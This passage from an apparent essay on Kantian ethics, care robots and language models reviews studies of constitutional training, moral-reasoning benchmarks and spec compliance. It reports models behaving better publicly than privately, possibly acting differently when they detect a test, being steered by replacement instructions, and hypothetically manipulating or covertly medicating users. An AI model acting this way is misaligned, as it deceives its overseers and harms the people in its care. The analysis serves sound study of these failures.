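Sparrow and Sparrow's earlier objection concerns robots that offer companionship. They argue that real friendship and love involve responding appropriately in an open-ended range of situations, which no algorithm can fully specify, and that some of these responses make sense only between creatures who can suffer and die. From this they build an argument that ends with Kant:

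1. Robots cannot care about anyone.
2. People can therefore feel cared for by a robot only if they are deluded about it, perhaps unconsciously.
3. So anyone who uses robots to make people feel cared for intends to deceive them.
4. Intending to deceive people, even to make them happy, treats them as objects to manipulate and not as ends in themselves.

They add that the delusion harms its victims, because most people want to be loved, not just to believe that they are. In 2006 they also wrote that no robot would hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Chatbots have since made that claim out of date, which makes the moral argument more urgent.

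The second premise is too strong. A man can know that Paro is a machine and still find it soothing to stroke. Sparrow and Sparrow admit that people may enjoy a robot without being deceived, but they compare this to enjoying an interesting view from a window and doubt that such enjoyment would do much lasting good. They also count unconscious reactions as part of the delusion. By that standard, someone who cries at a film is deluded about the actors. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) report that Sorell and Draper use a much stricter test, under which a robot deceives only if its design misleads people into believing it is a real human being or animal.

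Severe dementia is harder, because some patients believe Paro is alive. Laitinen and colleagues describe a study in which nursing-home staff said it made no difference to them whether a resident saw Paro as a robot, a seal or a baby. They had been trained to accept the resident's own view. Whether the staff intend a resident to hold a false belief depends on whether they rely on that belief to comfort her. Her mistake is the means of comforting her if Paro comforts her only because she thinks it is her baby, but it is a side effect if she would enjoy the soft fur just as much knowing that Paro is a machine.

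That would be wrong on Sparrow and Sparrow's fourth premise, but so would much of what human carers do. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) point out in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* that people who look after patients with dementia often resort to misdirection and white lies. A nurse might tell a widow that her husband is at work, because hearing of his death would make her grieve again every afternoon. Anyone who accepts this lie cannot reject a robot just because it deceives. Kant would probably reject both, but that is an objection to deception in general rather than to robots in particular. The scale still differs, since the nurse lies to get the widow through a bad hour, while a robot companion might keep up a pretence of affection for years.

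Sparrow and Sparrow also observe that friends and pets make inconvenient demands, while owners can switch a robot off when it becomes tiresome. Some designers have tried to build robots that make demands too. Alice, a robot in the form of a girl, asks older people for small favours, such as opening a window. Laitinen and colleagues think these requests might make older people feel useful, but ask in what sense those people have really helped. They prefer robots that enable people to help one another, which would meet the same need without pretence.

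### Humanistic care

Coghlan considers whether robots might be unable to give what he calls *humanistic care*, in which patients draw comfort from seeing the carer express something of her own humanity, such as compassion, solidarity or the knowledge that she too will fall ill and die. The neurologist Oliver Sacks similarly wanted doctors to see the patient as a fellow traveller. Coghlan quotes a nurse who wore heavy protective clothing to treat people with Ebola. Her patients could not see her face or touch her skin, and she sometimes felt trapped inside the body of a robot.

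In Coghlan's view, robots cannot give humanistic care in the full sense because they have no mortality or suffering to share. Animals cannot give it either, although a dog may be fond of its owner. But he argues that a robot could give such care in a secondary sense. For example, an android might notice a lonely man's low mood and touch his shoulder as a sympathetic person would. A tight jacket that imitates the pressure of a hug might calm him too, but the android's touch would console him *because* it expresses human sympathy.

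This is possible and need not involve deception, but it does not answer Sparrow. A printed condolence card can console a widow because a friend chose it for her. If a company's software sent her the same card automatically, the words would still express sympathy, but nobody would have thought of her. The android's touch is like the automated card, so the man might be consoled without being recognised by anyone.

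This does not mean that robots should never do work that a sympathetic person could do. Kant's duty to help others concerns the ends they have adopted. If a patient wants human company, the people around her have a reason to provide it, and a lifelike machine is not what she wants. But a robot that brings her breakfast denies her nothing she wants if she would like it brought in silence.

### Washing, dressing and the toilet

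Some patients may prefer to have no other person present. Felber and colleagues argue that people usually wash, dress and use the toilet alone, partly to keep their self-respect. A helper's presence can therefore be humiliating, however kind the helper is. A robot could seem more like a tool. Felber and colleagues recommend that it not look human, because people feel more observed by humanlike machines.

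Their argument concerns what they call *social dignity*, which depends on how other people treat us and how we see ourselves. They set aside dignity in Kant's sense, which everyone has and nobody can lose, and which a robot in the bathroom can neither increase nor reduce. But a patient's wish for privacy is one of her ends, so it counts on Kant's account too. Insisting on a human helper on the grounds that she needs recognition would be like paying for piano lessons she never wanted.

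Felber and colleagues give reasons for their claim but no measurements, and they acknowledge two serious limits. Some people see a carer only when they need washing or dressing, so a robot that took over those tasks would leave them more isolated. They also say that users should always be able to stop the robot by button, phone or spoken command, but many people who need this help have dementia and might not manage that. The robot might frighten someone more than any nurse would if she does not understand what it is or why it is undressing her.

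A machine may sometimes give such patients more control. Felber and colleagues describe an easily distracted resident who takes a long time over meals. A nurse on a tight schedule hurries him, but a robot can wait for his plate. He does not have to understand the robot to benefit from the extra time. Felber and colleagues also object to treating people with dementia as if they had no wishes, since carers may dismiss a gesture or a refusal as a symptom when it is an attempt to communicate. Laitinen and colleagues similarly hold that someone whose abilities have declined keeps a right to "assisted self-determination", in which others help her decide rather than simply take over.

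### Whose values the robot applies

A robot that reminds people to take their medicine has to decide how often to repeat a reminder and when to call a doctor. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, two pioneers of machine ethics, scored each option from −2 to +2 on respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Misselhorn's example is a patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, when the likely complications are not too serious.

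| The carer… | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| keeps trying to persuade | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The Andersons' program learned from experts' judgements how to weigh such scores. A later version of its rule favours an option that scores at least one point better on avoiding harm, whatever its effect on autonomy. The rule would favour persuasion in the antibiotic case, because persuasion scores two points better. It would also favour forcing the patient to take the drug, if force scored as well as persuasion on avoiding harm. The Andersons' robot, a humanoid called Nao, could remind patients about their medicine, bring it to them and notify staff. It was only 58 centimetres tall and weighed 4.3 kilograms, so the rule could do little damage there, but it would be dangerous in a stronger robot.

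Misselhorn mainly objects that experts chose the values. Reasonable people weigh health, privacy and independence differently, and she thinks it is paternalistic for experts alone to decide for the patient, who is most affected. She proposes a "moral avatar", a care system that learns its user's own values. Interviews with older people would first establish which values matter in care. The user would then work through scenarios, such as whether the robot should check on her whenever she has not moved for a while, or send her medical data to a hospital. The system would infer from her answers how she ranks her values, apply that ranking to new situations and revise it when she disagrees. The user could override any decision.

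This comes closer to furthering a person's own ends than any of the formal models, because the modeller no longer decides what benefits her. The override is essential, though, because a ranking inferred from earlier answers only predicts what she would accept. A woman may rank health above privacy and still not want a camera in her bathroom tonight. As long as she can stop the robot, she keeps what O'Neill requires, a real chance to refuse. Misselhorn also considers a Kantian worry that people give up some autonomy when they delegate moral decisions to machines. She replies that the avatar decides only what its user cannot decide for herself at the time, such as whether to remind her of a pill she is about to forget.

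The avatar is meant only for people who are physically frail but mentally able, which leaves out the hardest cases. Someone might train one early and rely on it after developing dementia, much like a living will. But a man who guarded his privacy all his life may come to love company, and an avatar that kept visitors away would then be following preferences he no longer has.

Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, use Kant more loosely. They offer designers two principles, autonomy and vulnerability, as points of orientation. Autonomy means acting on principles that you can imagine anyone else endorsing, and vulnerability means that everybody depends on other people. They model these principles on certain ideas in Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* that guide inquiry although nobody can experience their objects. Pirni and colleagues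 state that their principles do not impose the constraints of the categorical imperative, so a robot designed this way would not represent the humanity formula even if it worked well.

They also insist that neither principle ever takes priority, even in extreme conflicts. This may stop designers from forgetting one of them, but it gives a robot no guidance when a vulnerable patient refuses help. Pirni and colleagues expect robots to learn how to act in such cases partly from people's approval and disapproval. That is risky in a care home, where a resident who never complains would teach the robot that everything it does to her is fine.

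### What older people think

There is little direct evidence about what older people want from care robots. Felber and colleagues cite a pilot study in which people with dementia were curious about a robot that talked them through everyday tasks but were reluctant to have one at home. In another study they cite, people with mild dementia had mixed feelings about an assistive robot and wanted it to know more about their history, activities and medication. Laakasuo and colleagues discussed a robot nurse with thirty Finnish care-home residents, who were divided over whether a human would be better.

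Teleoperation has been better received. Laitinen and colleagues describe a pilot study in which a nurse used a robot with a stethoscope to examine older adults remotely. The adults said it felt as if the nurse were present, but the nurses were frustrated because they could not touch their patients.

Larger surveys of the general public are easier to find. In a 2017 survey of European Union citizens cited by Laitinen and colleagues, 45% felt at least moderately comfortable with robots providing services or companionship to elderly or infirm people, while 61% had a positive view of robots and AI in general. Most respondents were presumably thinking of care for other people rather than for themselves.

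Sparrow and Sparrow warn that even favourable answers from older people can mislead. Residents in one early trial were enthusiastic about a robot, but they may have enjoyed having researchers ask for their opinions. Sparrow and Sparrow suggest that a deliberative poll would be a better test. A representative group of older people would question roboticists and their critics at length before voting. The organisers would have to offer real alternatives, such as shorter visits from a human carer or more public money for care, because a choice between a robot and nobody would reveal little. Sparrow and Sparrow predict that older people would reject most of the proposed uses. Judging by Felber and colleagues' argument, help in the bathroom might be an exception.

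## Language models trained or instructed to respect persons

Before HERA can judge whether a care robot may hide Ruth's medicine, a programmer has to fill in a model of the case by hand. With a language model, a designer could instead describe the case in English and add Kant's principle as another sentence. A language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models trained further to answer requests.

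### Giving a model the principle in words

The simplest method is for a developer to write an instruction, such as "Never treat anyone merely as a means", at the top of a conversation. The model's answers then depend partly on that sentence. The instruction does not change the network itself, so it has no effect on other conversations.

Developers can also train the principle into the network. In constitutional training, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a request, criticises its answer using a written list of principles (the "constitution") and rewrites it. The developer then trains the network on many requests and their rewritten answers, adjusting its parameters to make such answers more likely. After that, the model no longer needs the constitution in its prompt.

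Neither training nor instructing a language model to respect persons requires anyone to define "merely as a means". Lindner and Bentzen had to choose between two readings of "treated as a means", whereas a language model relies on what it has learned from how people use the phrase. This saves a lot of work, and the model can take account of words like "reluctantly" or "tricked", for which HERA has no variable unless somebody adds one.

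It also makes the result harder to check. Anyone who reads HERA's rule can work out that it lets the robot hide the medicine. Nobody can yet tell from a language model's weights whether it follows Kleingeld's account of mere use, O'Neill's, or some mixture that changes with the wording of the question. A developer could put Kleingeld's definition in the instructions, but the model would still have to judge whether somebody's consent was genuine.

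### A Kantian constitution for a small model

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested constitutional training with Kantian principles. They first trained Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, to be helpful without teaching it to refuse anything. They then wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. Three were based on Kantian ethics, consequentialism and virtue ethics respectively. The fourth, which they called Subordinate, adapted Aristotle's account of the natural slave into instructions to serve human authority.

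Article VII of the Kantian constitution forbids using anyone merely as a means to other people's welfare and makes each person's body, labour and agency inviolable without consent. Another article forbids harm that the agent intends as a means, but may allow harm that the agent only foresees. A third forbids breaking a moral rule even to prevent other people from breaking it more often, which rules out the kind of trade Nozick described.

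The constitution departs from Kant by allowing exceptions in catastrophes. It also includes no general duty to help others and none to develop one's own talents, so it covers little of the positive half of the humanity formula. Del Pinal and colleagues removed the labels from the constitutions and had two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate them. Both gave this one ten out of ten for deontology. But the rating scale came from an encyclopedia entry on deontological ethics in general, so a perfect score does not mean that the constitution captures Kant's formula.

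A much larger model, Hermes 3, wrote the training answers by criticising and revising a first attempt over three rounds. When asked for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the untreated model listed more than thirty-five, starting with gossip and false accusations. The final Kantian answer was a refusal, on the grounds that harming the co-worker would break the prohibition on "using others merely as means to our own ends".

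This refusal is right, but the reason given for it is doubtful. Someone who smears a rival to win a promotion usually treats the rival as an obstacle, like the spectator whom the usher shoves aside. On Kerstein's definition, the people he uses are the colleagues who believe the rumour and pass it on. A model that learns from such answers may learn to apply the phrase "merely as a means" to any deliberate harm.

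Del Pinal and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 samples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half responses to harmful requests. In broad training, the harmful requests covered weapons, cybercrime, harassment, misinformation and other subjects. In narrow training, they were all about harassment or all about illegal acts. The researchers then gave every model 240 harmful requests, five times each, and had Claude Sonnet 4 classify the answers. Before this training, the model answered harmfully 92.1% of the time. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after training.

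| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 |
| Kantian | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 |

The improvement extended to subjects that the training had left out. The Kantian model trained only on illegal acts gave harmful answers to 15.2% of requests for misinformation, down from 90.7%. The one trained only on harassment gave them to 36.7% of requests about chemical and biological weapons, down from 97.6%. Del Pinal and colleagues call this "emergent alignment", the reverse of an earlier finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general.

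These effects are large for so little training, but they are not specifically Kantian, since the consequentialist constitution worked about as well. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would also have scored a perfect 0%.

### Agreeing with rules whatever the consequences

To find out whether the models had learned different moral outlooks, Del Pinal and colleagues showed them 360 statements and asked whether each was something they would say. A hundred of the statements tested for deontology. Before constitutional training, the model's answers agreed with deontology 63% of the time. The percentages after this training were as follows:

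| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian | 63 | 96 | 94 |
| Virtue ethics | 69 | 65 | 60 |
| Subordinate | 30 | 79 | 73 |
| Consequentialist | 13 | 32 | 56 |

Narrow Kantian training raised agreement to well over 90%, although the training answers were about harassment or crime, not moral theory. Broad Kantian training left agreement at 63%, but explicit disagreement fell from 26% to 12% because the model hedged more often. The broad training also cut agreement with utilitarian statements from 61% to 16%, whereas the broadly trained consequentialist model agreed with 82% of them.

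Del Pinal and colleagues explain this by hypothesizing that a network learns to imitate many kinds of writer as it learns to predict text, and that later training mostly selects one of these personas. A few hundred answers can therefore bring out a Kantian character that the network already learned from books and websites. If this is right, the character will be only as good as the accounts of Kant in those texts, many of which reduce his ethics to following rules.

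The test has the same weakness. One of its statements endorses following moral rules and doing the correct thing "without consideration for what the consequences may be". Agreeing with this is different from accepting the humanity formula. A person could follow rules about diet or dress whatever the consequences without caring about anyone. Someone who makes other people's ends her own has to think about consequences, because she cannot help them otherwise.

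The Subordinate models illustrate the problem. After narrow training, they agreed with deontology 79% and 73% of the time, more than the virtue-ethics models did. When asked about duties that hold regardless of consequences, one of them agreed because it was there to carry out its assigned duties "without question". The constitution that produced this answer requires the model to accept its ends from someone else, which is nearly the opposite of Kant's idea of a person.

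When a Kantian model trained only on answers about harassment was asked whether it should maximise happiness, its output included the objection that we cannot "use others merely as means to this end". This result is more encouraging because the output applies the phrase correctly to a new subject. However, the model may simply have been repeating similar phrases from its training answers.

A better test would use pairs of cases that have the same outcome and differ only in how a person is treated. For example, Ruth's robot could offer her the medicine openly in one story and hide it in her porridge in the other, and her health would improve equally in both. A Kantian model should classify only the hidden medicine as wrong, while a simple consequentialist model should rate both cases the same unless it predicts that the deception will cause some further harm.

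### Judging means, deception and manipulation

In 2024 Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues ran roughly this kind of test for harm. They turned causal diagrams into templates and had a language model fill them in as short stories. In some versions the harm was a necessary means to a good result, and in others it was a side effect. GPT-4 and Claude 2 judged the harm less permissible when it was a means, as human participants did. Both models are several generations old, but they drew the distinction behind Lindner and Bentzen's Reading 1 without being given a definition of a but-for cause. The result shows that the models agreed with a common human intuition, which need not match Kant's view.

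*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) looked at newer models and a wider range of moral considerations. It reanalysed MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas with marking criteria that philosophers wrote. Models had scored a disappointing 60–75% when they discussed the dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar instead had them write the marking criteria, then checked how much of the philosophers' list each model covered.

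| Model | Ordinary answer (%) | List of criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |

Mistral-7B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing criteria, so the task may not measure skill in moral reasoning. The scoring doesn't penalize irrelevant points, and a long list will match many of the philosophers' points. Still, the result suggests that even Mistral-7B could identify much of what matters morally before anyone gave it a Kantian constitution.

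Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only the models or only the philosophers raised, using 100 dilemmas and eleven models. The models raised deception or manipulation 185 times where the philosophers had not, while the philosophers raised it 23 times where a model had not. For respect for dignity, the figures were 50 for the models and 4 for the philosophers. For general duties and rights, they were 31 and 101. These counts leave out every point that both sides made, so the low figure for dignity does not mean that the philosophers ignored it. The counts do show that current models bring up dignity and manipulation without prompting, at least when given a dilemma and asked what matters.

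Zhu and Lazar's third result is weaker. GPT-5.4 judged 44% of the philosophers' criteria too specific and proposed new wording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some of the original criteria may well have been unfair, but it is hard to put much trust in the new score because both models were among those being tested.

Noticing a consideration is also easier than weighing it correctly every time. Zhu and Lazar cite work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) found similar instability. They gave eleven models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and some older ones, scenarios in which governments restricted rights from the Universal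 Declaration of Human Rights, such as free expression. They scored each answer from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse).

Most models accepted restrictions on rights more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 was the worst, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Answers also changed when the models had to give a number instead of writing a paragraph. Restricting a right does not always mean using somebody, since a quarantine limits people's movement without using them. But the correct verdict on a restriction cannot depend on the language of the question.

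Samway and colleagues could also change a model's answers substantially by telling it that it was a staunch defender of individual rights, or of government authority. This is a drawback of giving a model its principles through instructions, because whoever writes the next instruction can give it different ones.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The companies that make ChatGPT and Claude each publish a long document about how they want their models to behave. Neither adopts the humanity formula, but both address manipulation and people's right to decide for themselves.

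On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new text's warning against a model that "privately decides" what somebody really wants. He explains that the model should tell people when it thinks they are making a mistake and then let them make it. For example, it may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

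By that standard, a program that is 98% sure Ruth would accept the medicine still has to ask her.

The strongest wording on manipulation is in the "red-line principles" of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which prohibit using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version leaves these principles unchanged.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) treats manipulation as closely related to dishonesty. A guide by another author, also called *Claude’s Constitution*, lists non-deception and non-manipulation under honesty. Anthropic's document says Claude should not influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and should practically never lie, even to be kind. Korsgaard's test rules out the same methods. A Claude model that followed the rule on lying could not tell a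 widow with dementia that her husband was at work, as a nurse might.

Mowshowitz sees the Model Spec as a set of rules and the constitution as an attempt to shape a character. The contrast is only partial, because OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for good judgement in situations that the instructions do not explicitly address, and the constitution has some fixed prohibitions.

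Both documents also address who controls the model, which Kant's formula does not. Under the Model Spec, developers give instructions within limits set by OpenAI, and users give instructions within limits set by both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends this chain of command partly as a way of respecting human autonomy, since a model that pursued its own idea of humanity's good could override people's choices. Anthropic's constitution gives the highest priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, ahead of other ethical considerations.

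The humanity formula protects everyone an action affects, whereas an assistant usually serves its user first. Suppose a woman wants help with a message that will persuade her brother to lend her money she cannot repay. By writing it, the model would help her pursue her own ends, but it would also help her make the kind of false promise Kant condemns. Supporting the user's agency does not protect her brother. That protection must come from OpenAI's values of harm minimisation and care, because care includes attention to other people affected by the model's work.

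These documents may not apply to every product a care home might use. Anthropic notes that some of its models for specialised uses do not fully fit the constitution.

### From judgement to conduct

A model can state a principle and judge other people by it without following it. Researchers usually test these three abilities separately, but *SpecEval* (2025) tests whether they are consistent with each other. It takes a statement from a developer's published rules, generates requests that test it, and has models judge whether the answers comply. Across sixteen models from six developers and more than a hundred statements, it found gaps in consistency of up to 20%. In one example, GPT-4.1 gave a user unrealistic guarantees, contrary to a rule about being "rationally optimistic", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered more balanced encouragement.

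These failures came from models whose developers had written the rules and wanted the models to follow them. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI describes the Model Spec as the behaviour it is working toward and says its models do not yet fully reflect it.

*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) examines how language models behave under social pressure. In each of more than 600 simulations, ten characters played by the same model talked for sixteen turns, while a script moved the conversation from harmless topics to sexual pressure, shaming and threats of exclusion. Each character could speak publicly, whisper to another character or write a private monologue. Depending on the simulation, the characters received no ethical instructions, plain rules, rules with reasons, or a description of themselves as capable of ethical reflection.

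In an earlier study, Fukui found that plain rules made Llama 3.3 70B's characters behave more correctly in public than in private, and that adding reasons for the rules narrowed the gap. The new study reproduced this for Llama in Japanese, but not for GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next-80B or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fukui also found no clear link between how closely the characters echoed the wording of their instructions and how much they seemed to deliberate, apply values consistently or attend to one another as individuals. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, compares this to patients who learn to talk fluently about empathy without changing their behaviour.

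The comparison is apt, but the evidence is weak. The correlations are based on only 24 group averages. The measure of deliberation, which Fukui links to Kant's idea of practical reason, counts phrases such as "if … then" and "from her perspective". A character who wrote "If she refuses, then we could threaten her instead" would score well. The private monologues are also text that the model writes in its role, so they may not reveal what produced its public remarks.

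Much of a chatbot's conduct consists of words. If it flatters a lonely user into paying for another month, it has manipulated her. Testing its answers therefore tests its behaviour. Such a test is much weaker evidence about a model that controls a care robot, because a model that refuses to explain how to drug someone's porridge might still hide a pill in the porridge to complete a task. To test for this, engineers could put the model in charge of a simulated kitchen and tell it to get the medicine into Ruth, without mentioning ethics. They could then have her refuse the medicine and check whether the model hides it in her food.

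Even that test would mislead if the model behaved better when it detected a simulation, or worse because it treated the task as having no real consequences. To prevent the second problem, OpenAI's new Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. Mowshowitz asks why the rule mentions only side effects. That is a fair question, because when a robot uses a person as a means, what that person suffers is an intended effect.

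### Older doubts about machines

Zhu and Lazar recall that, until recently, many people thought a machine could acquire moral understanding only if somebody programmed a moral theory into it, or if it learned values from people's choices or through an artificial version of moral development. Training on text now seems to be another way. McDonald's doubt that neural networks could supply more than descriptive facts looks much weaker now that language models bring up dignity, manipulation and consent unprompted. These models also strengthen Danaher's reply to Purves and colleagues, because they make many recognisable moral judgements even though nobody has written down a complete moral code for them.

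McDonald's point that philosophers disagree about who counts as a person still applies to a language model, which is trained on their arguments and can argue for any side. Zhu and Lazar say that their results do not settle whether a model makes its judgments for the right sort of reasons. None of these experiments shows that a model can act from duty.

Language models could also fix the main weakness of formal models. An engineer could have a language model read a description of Ruth's morning and fill in HERA's entries, including `Consents(Ruth, hide) = false`, then let the formal rule compute the verdict. The language model would make the difficult judgements and might get them wrong, but each would appear on a separate line, where a nurse who knows Ruth could correct it before the robot acted.
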